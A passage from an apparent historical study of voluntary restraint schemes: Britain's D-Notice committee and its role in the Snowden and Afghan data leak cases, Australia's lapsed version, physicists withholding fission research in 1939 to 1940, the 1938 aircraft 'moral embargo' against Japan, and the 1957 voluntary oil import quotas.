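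Rusbridger may have misread the committee, but he did not misread the government. He told Declassified Australia's *Revealed* (2025) that officials had made clear they would try to stop publication if the newspaper did not cooperate. *The Guardian* destroyed its London copies of the files under GCHQ's supervision and carried on reporting from New York. In October Prime Minister David Cameron said that he did not want to have to use "injunctions or D-Notices" against the paper. Like Wilson, Cameron made D-Notices sound like a penalty, but they are advisory and cannot stop a newspaper from publishing. The secretary had to explain this to people who asked what Cameron meant.

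It is unclear when the newspaper started to consult the committee. In December 2013, the editor, Rusbridger, told MPs that he had consulted the secretary, Andrew Vallance, on every Snowden story except one about spying on delegates to a G20 conference (Ponsford, 2013, *Rusbridger*). One passage in the committee's minutes matches his account, but another dates the first requests for advice to late July. Rusbridger added that Vallance usually found nothing damaging to national security in the stories, although he had not cleared the newspaper completely.

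Even perfect compliance in London would not have kept the material secret, because the *New York Times* was publishing it too. But by May 2014, according to the DPBAC's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2014), *The Guardian* was passing the secretary's advice on to its foreign partners, which gave the committee some influence over newspapers outside the scheme. Paul Johnson, the deputy editor of *The Guardian*, joined the committee that month.

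Critics on the left regard his appointment as a surrender. Declassified UK's *How the UK Security Services neutralised the country's leading liberal newspaper* makes the charge in its title. *The Guardian's direct collusion with media censorship by secret services exposed* (Scripps, 2019) cites minutes from 2018 in which the chairman thanked Johnson for helping to restore links with the newspaper. The closer relationship is well documented, but *The Guardian* kept publishing Snowden material while it was consulting the committee, and the chairman's thanks do not show that it dropped stories it would otherwise have run. Outsiders cannot check because the consultations are confidential, which is also what makes editors willing to take part.

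Rusbridger was lukewarm about the system, which he called "the least worst option". He preferred the American practice of speaking directly to the agency concerned, because the British secretary is not an expert on the documents and has to relay the questions.

### Outsiders, platforms and independence

The DSMA Committee's *About the system* concedes that the scheme has "never been wholly effective". Some small British outlets have never followed it, and foreign websites are beyond its influence. Technology companies also stay out, which matters more because they distribute much of what the public reads. Dodds told the Australian officials that the "tech giants" were unwilling to take part and that he believed they wanted to bargain with the government directly.

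The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) record an enquiry about Strava, an app for sharing running routes. Service personnel at some of Britain's most sensitive bases had uploaded their runs, and anyone could use the data to trace them and their families. A journalist who had discovered this asked for advice, and Dodds asked him to leave out anything that could help someone gain access to the bases. The original exposure came from the personnel and the app, neither of which the committee was set up to advise.

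Doubts about the committee's independence mostly concern the Ministry of Defence, which provides its chairman, employs its secretary and gives it a meeting room. According to the Australian notes of the 2022 briefing, the ministry's press office sees the secretary as a "brother-in-arms". Dodds also said that he could break a journalist's confidence if the credibility of the system was at stake, and that the threshold for doing so was "in the mind of the duty adviser". No written rules set that threshold. However, the media members outnumber the officials and can veto a notice. In 2013 they and the then secretary opposed closer administrative ties with the ministry's communications staff.

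The veto covers standing notices but not the secretary's letters to editors. In October 2023, after reports that SAS soldiers had gone to Cyprus, the secretary sent a letter warning editors that publishing such information "contravenes the DSMA notice code" and that they should seek advice first. An editor could easily read that as a prohibition. The journalist Matt Kennard published the letter in July 2025.

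### The Afghan data leak

The committee played a small part in one of the longest recent news blackouts in Britain. The Ministry of Defence had accidentally released the personal details of many Afghans seeking help under a British relocation scheme, who would be at risk if the Taliban obtained the list. A journalist who found out asked for advice and agreed not to publish.

The ministry went to court anyway. On September 1, 2023, a High Court judge granted a super-injunction, an order that also bars people from revealing that it exists. The judgment in *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown* explains that the order bound everyone who had notice of it. ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case* describes it as reportedly the first made against the whole world. It lasted until July 15, 2025. Dodds told his committee afterwards that the secretariat had given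 its advice in the normal way and had no part in applying for the order. The acting chairman said officials had gone to court because so many lives were at stake.

The account is Dodds's own, but nothing in the public record contradicts it. If it is right, the voluntary system restrained the one journalist who used it, and the government still did not consider that enough. The government could not know who else had the data, and the committee's advice could not restrain people who never asked for it.

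### Australia's version

Robert Menzies's government copied the British model closely. In letters from 1950 held by the University of Melbourne, newspaper proprietors and the Australian Broadcasting Commission agreed to the plan, and the system began in 1952. According to the National Archives of Australia's *D Notices* (2020), the defence minister chaired the committee, which in 1982 had sixteen media representatives and four from his department. As in Britain, editors faced no penalty for ignoring a notice. Early subjects included atomic tests at Woomera. By 1974 only four notices remained, one of them protecting the whereabouts of Vladimir and Evdokia Petrov, a Soviet couple who had defected twenty years earlier.

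The Australian committee last met in 1982. That year's review confirmed the four notices, which then lapsed through disuse and were never formally abolished. The reasons are less certain, though disuse and distrust fit this quiet ending better than a single dispute would. Independent Australia links the decline to protests against the Vietnam War, but those had ended about a decade before the last meeting. Declassified Australia reports that many journalists ignored the notices, and academics working on a revival blame a loss of trust between media and officials.

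Officials became interested again in 2019, after federal police raided the public broadcaster ABC and the home of a News Corp journalist over stories based on leaks. They contacted the British committee that year, and staff from several departments and agencies attended the 2022 briefing. UTS (2025) describes renewed proposals from writers for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. In February 2026 a senator questioned the Home Affairs department about its meetings with the British committee. Home Affairs replied that the Attorney-General's Department now had the main role in examining the idea. Australia has not yet revived the scheme.

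### How much the Official Secrets Acts explain

Parliament passed the Official Secrets Act of 1911 a year before the committee began, so the British scheme has always had a secrecy law behind it. The current act, from 1989, allows prosecutors to charge journalists over some damaging disclosures and contains no public interest defence, which gives an editor with a leaked intelligence document a reason to ask the committee for advice.

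But following the advice gives an editor no legal protection. When the Australian Federal Police asked whether a journalist could use the advice as a defence under the Official Secrets Act, Dodds replied that there was "no legal basis for this". MPs accused Rusbridger of a crime under the Terrorism Act for sending files abroad, although he had by then consulted Vallance for months. In the Snowden and Afghan cases, the more immediate background threat was an injunction, which can stop a story before it appears.

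Australia's experience also suggests that tough secrecy laws don't necessarily produce voluntary restraint. The journalist and academic Peter Greste told Declassified Australia that possessing a classified document can expose a reporter there to at least five years in prison, and that calling officials about it invites an investigation. After meeting him in 2024, Dodds concluded that the severity and complexity of Australian law left "little space" for a voluntary system, especially given how badly trust had broken down. Moderate legal risk may encourage editors to consult the secretary, but severe risk makes consulting him dangerous because it reveals that they have secret information.

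The Official Secrets Acts therefore probably do more to explain why British editors ask for advice than why they follow it. The editor of the airfield story left out details even though anyone could find them on Google Earth and a prosecution over them seems very unlikely. An Australian police official who attended the 2022 briefing attributed the British system's success to a relationship with the media "built over decades".

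## Nuclear physicists withhold fission papers, 1939 to 1945

The press schemes in Britain and America relied on a government-backed office or committee. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had no such backing when he tried to stop publication on uranium in early 1939. Szilard had neither a job nor a home at the time, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*.

Szilard had been thinking about nuclear explosives for more than five years. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in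 mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that two German chemists had split the uranium nucleus with neutrons, a process called fission. Each fission uses up one neutron. If it releases more than one, and enough of these split other nuclei, the reaction can sustain itself and grow, which might make a power source or a bomb possible. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released.

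### Szilard's campaign

Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, was one of the people most likely to make the measurement. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's, to tell Fermi that the subject ought to stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

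On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group in the field. He mentioned bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he did not ask Joliot to withhold anything. He explained that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and had not decided, and he promised to cable if they did.

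Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy. The French had good reason to think he would publish first if they waited. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on March 3, using radium that Szilard rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend, and Fermi's group confirmed them with a different experiment. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, they sent their papers to the *Physical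 Review*, the main American physics journal.

Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority, and he arranged for the journal to delay them. He changed his mind when he heard about the French note, since he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also expected Joliot to agree to withhold his results if the Americans kept withholding theirs, because they would be reading his work while he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

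While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends tried to work out a plan. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him the terms. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them until publication was clearly harmless. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

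The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, and Niels Bohr also joined, although Bohr doubted that anyone could build a fission bomb or hide important results from military experts. The main group that had not yet agreed was in Paris.

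### Joliot's refusal

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled on April 5 that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on February 24 about neutron experiments by Richard Roberts of the Carnegie group. To the physicists in Paris, the Americans seemed to have already broken the agreement they were now proposing. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, but the three physicists cited the press release in their cable.

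Szilard answered that Roberts had seen only delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus give off seconds later, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. He added that Roberts's group had since promised to cooperate, and asked whether the French would delay their papers too. Joliot replied that he favored publishing now.

He gave his reasons in a letter of April 19. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's concern and that he agreed with the principle. His only reasons, he said, were that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained clearly how much energy fission might release, and that an agreement could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

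Joliot's collaborators later remembered several more reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team feared that rivals who published would eclipse them, making it harder to raise money for research on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. They found it hard to believe that everyone would obey an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had promoted it.

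Joliot's objections were fair given what he knew. He had received a vague letter, a friendly letter from Fermi that did not mention secrecy, and then a request to stop publishing after his rivals appeared to have talked to the press. But the published material did not yet include a reliable neutron count, and his demand for universal agreement was hard to satisfy while his own laboratory did not take part.

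His answer ended the attempt. Pegram, who did not know how many physicists had agreed, decided that secrecy was hopeless. Szilard later heard that Rabi had influenced Pegram. On a visit to Illinois, Rabi had found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence, as the scheme intended. The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers in April, and on April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission.

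### From private restraint to Breit's committee

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the United States and the Soviet Union, both still neutral, mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a reactor made of uranium and graphite, and asked Tate not to print them yet. He also used the paper as leverage, having Albert Einstein warn the government that it would be published unless someone delayed it. Szilard intended to publish unless officials both asked him not to and gave the research more support.

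Szilard wanted the government's uranium committee, chaired by Lyman Briggs, to deal with secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, since they had not yet established their reputations and stood to lose the most. The committee left the matter to the scientists. At its late April meeting, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

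Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a way to do so. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and had a seat on its research arm, the National Research Council. Smyth dates Breit's proposal for a censorship committee to a council meeting in April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. The academy's *The Academy in World War II* describes a proposal that spring and a formal committee in June, so Breit may have raised the idea in April and written to most of the editors later.

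On June 15 the *Physical Review* still published one important paper, a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Less than three weeks earlier Louis Turner of Princeton had sent Szilard a paper predicting that such a process would lead to another new element, which could undergo fission. That element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to withhold his paper, partly by implying that an official effort to hold back papers was already under way. McMillan and Abelson had not seen what their result had to do with fission. Scientists from as far away as Britain protested the publication, and their protests helped win support for Breit's plan.

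Under the plan, editors who were unsure whether to print a paper sent it for prior review, either straight to Breit or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the new Reference Committee. Breit mailed papers on uranium to a subcommittee that included Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor its decision. The subcommittee let harmless papers through. Only a limited number of researchers saw the others, but Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

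The full committee covered every field of possible military interest. Within a year it had the cooperation of 237 journals, according to the National Academy of Sciences. There seems to be no published total for the papers it stopped. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that Tate drew up in March 1946, but the list covers only the *Physical Review*. Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium. The journal received the earlier one in January 1941. Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946) published it as *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, with a note that it "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war".

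### Why physicists complied in 1940

Much of the difference from 1939 came from the war. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were overrunning France when Breit wrote to the editors. NIST's *World War II Research* also links effective control of the journals to the German invasion of Denmark and Norway that April.

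Breit's scheme was also better organized. A physicist no longer had to rely on private promises, because the journals would hold back a rival's paper on the same terms as his own. The request came from the National Academy rather than from a few refugees, and the promise of eventual credit made the sacrifice smaller. But foreign competition had also subsided, and members of the Paris team escaped to England when France fell. It is therefore unclear whether the scheme would have survived in 1939 if someone had kept refusing to take part.

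In his official history, Smyth praised American scientists for their "complete cooperation". He also noted that so many physicists soon moved into war work that the committee had almost no papers left to judge. Time's *Hush Hushed* (1942) put the share of physicists working on military problems at nearly three in four, up from one in four a year earlier. The committee still formally existed in June 1945, but its hardest test probably lasted little more than a year.

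It is doubtful how much the law contributed to this restraint. When Tate prepared to release the withheld papers in 1946, he consulted Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he was nervous about the "spy scare hysteria" and sent Tate to Richard Tolman, who had led the wartime bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that authors and editors had no legal obligation to consult anyone, but that an article might still conflict with the Espionage Act, so a prudent editor would take advice. Tolman thought it was a little late to stop the letters by the time Tate asked, and many of the papers, including those on plutonium, appeared in April.

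### The programmes that followed the 1939 papers

The April 1939 estimate from Paris quickly prompted action in Germany and Britain. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the German response almost day by day. The physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which held a conference on April 29 and decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. On April 24 Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth separately told the German War Office that an explosive might be possible. George Thomson alerted the British government, and by April 26 a minister was asking colleagues to obtain Belgian uranium. The evidence for the Soviet Union is weaker, and Weart says only that the French work may have played a role there.

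It is much harder to say what would have happened if Joliot had waited. *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the AI research institute MIRI of a report by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that his publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes, but MIRI notes that nobody had separately vetted the report's conclusions. Weart believes that few laboratories had both the equipment and the interest to do the experiment. But Germany had some of the world's best nuclear scientists, and in June 1939 one of them, Siegfried Flügge, published his own calculation that uranium could produce an "exceedingly violent explosion". By the autumn, almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared. Secrecy in April might have delayed the German programme by some months, but it is hard to believe it would have prevented one.

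An early start did not decide much either. British research had almost lapsed when Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch calculated in the spring of 1940 that a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would be enough for a bomb. In June 1939 Peierls had hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He went ahead because a bomb would require separating uranium-235, which then seemed improbable. He had considered the danger carefully, but within a year his own work had overturned that judgment.

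### The graphite measurement

The reactor Szilard had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but he kept the value secret after Pegram asked him to.

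Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs many neutrons. By Weart's account they then gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. He suggests that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

The withheld value, the German error and the shortage of deuterium are documented, but the effect that publishing the value would have had is conjecture. To build a bomb using the American value, German physicists would have had to trust it over their own, find enough pure graphite and uranium, build a working reactor, and turn its plutonium into a weapon before Germany's defeat. According to MIRI's summary, Grace's report finds that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project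 fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Pegram could not have known the Germans would make their error, so much of the value of his decision came from luck.

Secrecy also kept information from potential allies. The French physicists who reached England were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the American measurement could have led them to a different approach too.

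### Silence as a signal

When a whole field stops publishing, foreign scientists can guess that somebody has found a use for it. Szilard reasoned this way in letters he drafted to Joliot in April 1940, which asked whether the war had changed Joliot's mind and cited reports that Germany was preventing publication on uranium and doing the work in secret. A similar hint had partly prompted his first letter to Joliot. He had heard of a telegram from Halban with the words "Joliot's experiments secret" and inferred that the French were working on fission. They had not started when the telegram's recipient left Paris, though they soon did, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about.

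The American silence was easy to notice. Time reported that the National Academy and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 the magazine described the growing lack of scientific news as the year's biggest scientific news. Breit's committee covered many fields, which partly hid its interest in fission, as the decoy elements did in the 1943 press request. But a specialist could still notice that fission papers had disappeared.

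In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission, found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet intelligence already had reports of the British bomb project, so it is uncertain how much his letter added.

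## Companies asked to limit trade: aircraft in 1938 and oil in 1957

Physicists who withheld a paper on fission could still hope for credit after the war, but a company that turns down a sale usually loses the money for good and may lose the customer to a competitor. The US government asked aircraft makers to give up some sales in 1938 and oil importers to limit their imports in 1957. Nearly all the aircraft makers complied, while the oil scheme broke down in less than two years.

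### The letter to aircraft makers

In the spring of 1938, Japan was bombing Chinese cities and buying more and more military planes from American companies. *Bombing Planes* (1938), a report in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age, put Japan's April purchases of American planes and motors at nearly $2 million. On June 9 the State Department licensed the export of 14 more planes. In a telegram that month, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull reported that Japanese buyers had also approached an American company about an exceptionally large number of bombers. He objected mainly to the killing of civilians but also mentioned the danger to Americans and American interests abroad.

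On July 1 Joseph Green, who ran the State Department's arms control office, wrote to 148 people and companies in the aircraft business. Green (1938) told them that the department "would with great regret issue any licenses" to export aircraft, engines, parts or bombs to countries whose forces were attacking civilians from the air. He named no country, but Spain was already under a legal embargo, so it was clear he meant Japan. If a company could not get out of an existing contract, he suggested that it might wish to tell the department the terms before shipping anything. The policy became known as the "moral embargo".

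Green's letter, read literally, meant that he would still issue the licences. No law banned the sales, and The Spectator (1939) pointed out that some manufacturers might even face legal action for breaking their contracts. But manufacturers could see, without any threat from Green, that officials would usually hear of a sale before the planes left the country, because exporters had to register with the department and apply to it for licences. They could also see that a company that ignored the letter would need the same office's goodwill for its exports to other countries.

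Japan had imported $9 million worth of American aircraft in the first half of 1938, before the letter, according to the Otago Daily Times' *American Munitions* (1939). In January 1939 the State Department announced that the companies had complied, with the United Aircraft Corporation the "one outstanding exception". About a week later, on January 19, the company promised to "henceforth fully comply", as the Poverty Bay Herald's *Neutrality Pledge* (1939) reported. Its reasons for holding out are unclear.

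The Spectator's claim that manufacturers had exported practically no aeroplanes in six months was a little too generous. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Green recorded telling a Chinese diplomat, Tswen-ling Tsui, in early 1939 that American companies had stopped selling planes to Japan but had recently shipped some under contracts signed before June 1938 and sent mechanics to assemble them. Tsui suspected that American engineers were also in Japan to supervise the manufacture of American designs under licence, and Green admitted this was possible. New sales had almost ended, but deliveries took longer to stop, and the letter did nothing about technical help. The $9 million baseline also makes the request look more effective than it was, because Japanese buying had been rising quickly just before it.

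### From moral embargo to export control

The government extended the moral embargo after the Soviet Union invaded Finland on November 30, 1939. The next day, the news report *Unofficial Embargo* described plans to keep American warplanes from the Soviet Union. Soviet buyers had spent only $1 million on American war supplies in ten months but were reportedly trying to place large orders. On December 2, President Roosevelt asked exporters of aircraft and of materials essential to making them to consider the bombing of civilians before negotiating contracts (Roosevelt, 1939, *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians*). Later that month, the State Department added plans, plants and technical information for making aviation gasoline to the embargo, according to the Press Association's *Moral Embargo*.

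Japan protested that these measures had much the same effect as an export embargo and broke the two countries' 1911 commerce treaty. The State Department responded by citing its public statements on the bombing of civilians. Japan was right about the effect, since a buyer refused by every supplier is no better off than one facing a legal ban. But a request was easier to defend under the treaty than a law would have been, which may be one reason Washington preferred to ask.

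The United States gave notice in July 1939 that it was ending the treaty, and a year later Congress gave the president legal power to control exports needed for defence. Roosevelt soon used it to make embargoes on oil and scrap metal possible. *U.S. To Embargo War Materials As Defense Measure* (1940), a news report, said the official purpose was to conserve these materials for American use but called the new rules a "potent instrument" in dealing with Japan. The moral embargo seems to have ended because the government wanted to control many more goods and the treaty no longer prevented it, not because companies stopped complying.

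### Oil quotas without a law

American oil companies had voluntarily limited imports before. Kellam (1961), in *Regulation of Oil Imports*, writes that the larger ones cut imports by 25 percent in the early 1930s at President Hoover's urging, perhaps because they feared heavier taxes and restrictions. The government imposed a compulsory quota in 1933. It lapsed when the Supreme Court struck down the underlying law in 1935, but the large companies kept their imports at about the same level. The main worry in those years was that cheap foreign oil would lower domestic prices.

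By 1955 the official reason for limiting oil imports was national security. A cabinet committee feared that imports would discourage exploration and leave the country short of oil in a war, so officials asked importers to keep crude imports at the 1954 level of about 10 percent of domestic production. Gulf agreed "so long as other importers do likewise". That year Congress gave the president power to restrict any import that threatened to impair national security, so importers were bargaining under the threat of mandatory limits.

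The request worked reasonably well until the middle of 1956. But the companies' plans for the second half of 1957 implied imports equal to 17.8 percent of domestic production. On July 29, 1957, President Eisenhower approved the Voluntary Oil Import Program, run by a Navy captain, Matthew Carson. Outside the West Coast, each large importer received a quota 10 percent below its average imports for 1954 to 1956. Sinclair, for example, had averaged 69,100 barrels a day, so its quota was 62,200. Small importers could bring in roughly what they had planned, up to a limit. The West Coast, where production was falling, had no quotas until December, and its imports then stayed below the ceiling.

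The programme began without penalties, but the administrator published the results so that the public could see which companies had exceeded their quotas. Time's *Mutiny for the Bounty* reported that the companies imported 982,300 barrels a day in August 1957, 30 percent more than the target of 755,700. August was too early for a fair test, but the companies still forecast 849,300 barrels a day for the rest of the year. Carson rejected appeals for larger quotas from Sinclair and several others. Time found that only ten of the 22 companies facing cuts expected to meet their quotas by January.

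Sun Oil refused outright, saying it feared the antitrust laws. The fear was reasonable, because competitors who agree to restrict supply can face prosecution or private lawsuits, and a government request does not clearly protect them. In 1959 Attorney General William Rogers told the cabinet that his department could give no assurance against serious litigation, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Cabinet Meeting*.

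By March 1958 all but three substantial importers were complying, a large change from August, and in May the trade press called the programme 97 percent effective. Kellam regards this as a real success. But some companies had imported less than their quotas allowed, so the limits had little or no effect on them. The quotas also covered only crude oil at that point, so importers could bring in unfinished gasoline instead, which took business from American wells in much the same way. In June officials had to ask for limits on unfinished oils too.

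### Eastern States and the newcomers

Eisenhower (1958) had meanwhile added a penalty in *Executive Order 10761*, which told federal agencies to avoid imported petroleum from companies that exceeded their quotas. Every supplier of imported petroleum to these agencies also had to promise in its contract to "comply in all respects with the Voluntary Oil Import Program", which made the programme much less voluntary for them.

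Judge Youngdahl (1958) explained in *Eastern States Petroleum & Chem. Corp. v. Seaton* how the Eastern States Petroleum and Chemical Corporation came to risk losing two large government contracts. The company had contracts to buy 22,500 barrels of Kuwaiti oil a day, and 4,500 barrels of Wafra oil a day from a second Middle Eastern supplier. It left the Wafra oil out of its import forecast because it normally shipped that oil straight to a Japanese buyer, but the buyer's contract expired on June 30, 1957, and the company could not renew it. Officials used the incomplete forecast to set the company's quota at 18,300 barrels. Within hours of receiving the quota, Eastern States wired that it had made a clerical error.

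Carson would not raise the quota without proof that the company had tried hard to find another foreign buyer or get out of the contract. Eastern States said it then tried both and failed. It exceeded its quota in most months, peaking at 35,000 barrels a day in October 1957. Its monthly figures from September 1957 to August 1958 average about 27,000, the total of its two contracts, so the programme seems to have done little to change how much oil it bought. After the penalty took effect in April 1958, the company put the excess into bonded storage, which counted as compliance, until the tanks were full in late July. In August Youngdahl refused to block the penalty. By the autumn the company was importing almost four times its quota, according to Kellam.

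Restraint by the established importers made importing more attractive to everyone else, which was a larger problem for the programme than one stubborn company. Foreign crude was cheaper than American crude, and the quotas helped to keep American prices up, so any company that could still bring in foreign oil had an advantage over those that held back. By the middle of 1958 about fifty newcomers were seeking quotas. Outside the West Coast region, requests for increases came to about a million barrels a day, compared with a total quota of 713,100.

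Officials had expected domestic production to rise, which would have raised the total import quota and made room for new importers. Production fell instead, so officials told the established companies to cut their imports further. Companies that had cooperated from the start were now giving up business to new competitors. They could hardly count on the newcomers to show the same restraint, and no law prevented a company from importing without a quota.

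At a cabinet meeting in March 1959, Lewis Strauss, the acting secretary of commerce, reported that noncompliance by a few companies had "tended to demoralize" those that complied, and that some of the compliant companies now intended to withdraw. He also said the purchasing order had not achieved its purpose. On March 10 Eisenhower made the quotas mandatory and regretted that a few companies had been unwilling to join voluntarily. Outside the West Coast region, he limited imports of crude oil and most products to about 9 percent of demand. Kellam calls the change to mandatory quotas a "rather painless step" because it put the same obligation on everyone. Even so, about a third of importers had asked for changes to their quotas by the end of June.

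### Defence or protection

The large importers thought security was an excuse. In March 1959, Time's *“National Security” v. Free Trade* reported their view that the mandatory quotas were a victory for independent Texas producers, who had lobbied hard for them. They argued that a country worried about running out of oil in wartime should import more in peacetime and keep its own in the ground. They also pointed out that the order restricted oil from Canada, which an enemy was very unlikely to cut off. Eisenhower exempted Canadian and Mexican crude the following month. EPRINC (1957), an industry research body, had already warned that restricting imports too early could damage security as much as restricting them too late.

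The government's case had some merit. Between 1954 and 1958, domestic crude reserves grew by only 2.8 percent while demand for petroleum products grew by 15.5 percent, and companies will not explore if they cannot sell what they find. Eisenhower told the cabinet that in a modern war, an existing healthy industry would be worth more than one that took years to develop. The Suez crisis had also shown how easily a conflict could interrupt foreign supplies.

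But Time reported in early 1958 that Texas was letting its wells run only nine days a month because there was too much oil to sell. The idle wells were a useful reserve for wartime, but the immediate problem was a surplus. The cabinet committee had considered storing foreign crude, or having the government find oil and leave it in the ground, and rejected both as too expensive. It also thought government exploration was contrary to free enterprise. Quotas cost the Treasury little because consumers paid for them through higher prices. The government probably was sincere in wanting a strong oil industry for security, but that does not explain very well why it chose the remedy that paid domestic producers most directly.

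The 1958 version of the law made the two motives even harder to separate because it required officials to consider unemployment, lost investment and the welfare of individual industries when judging whether imports threatened security. Senator Paul Douglas objected that almost any industry could claim protection on those terms. He listed about fifty that might try, including the makers of clothespins, glacé cherries and rosaries. By March 1959 lobbyists for dental burs and wool gloves were also making security arguments. Eisenhower complained to the cabinet about special interests pressing "almost irresistibly" for such programmes.

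The argument that national security required a limit on oil imports outlasted the voluntary scheme by more than a decade. *US Petroleum Imports* (1969) repeated it. Philip Areeda took the other side in *Notes on a Meeting of the Cabinet Task Force*, a record of a discussion with President Nixon. He warned that the government would lose credibility if it invoked national security to give a powerful industry a benefit it could not justify on the merits. In 1970 the task force recommended abolishing the quotas, and the government abandoned them in 1973, according to Resources' *Continuity and Change in Oil Import Policy*.

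### Why the aircraft makers held back longer

Oil importers had much more money at stake than aircraft makers. If oil cost about $3 a barrel, the amount by which importers exceeded the target in August 1957 was worth about $120 million over half a year. Japan bought $9 million of aircraft in the first half of 1938, a much smaller sum even after allowing for inflation. But the comparison overstates the oil importers' sacrifice, because a refiner could replace foreign crude with American crude and lose only the difference in price. An aircraft maker that turned Japan away lost the whole sale, although British and French rearmament was bringing in other customers.

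How easily a new company could enter the business mattered more than the number of companies, which does not explain the result. Green wrote to 148 people and companies, while Carson began with 22 large importers facing cuts. Designing and building a military aircraft takes years, but a refiner could become an oil importer by signing a contract with a foreign supplier.

Officials could detect breaches fairly easily in both cases, because the State Department handled the export licences and Carson collected monthly import figures from each company. United Aircraft complied soon after officials named it, but Eastern States had already committed to buying the oil and could argue that its quota was based on a mistake.

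Officials also gave a more convincing reason in 1938 than in 1957. Few Americans wanted to defend the bombing of Chinese civilians, and The Spectator thought manufacturers had given way because the public, the State Department and the White House all agreed. Officials told oil importers that limiting imports served national defence, but the importers could see that it also helped the Texas producers who had demanded it.

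## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency's review of papers

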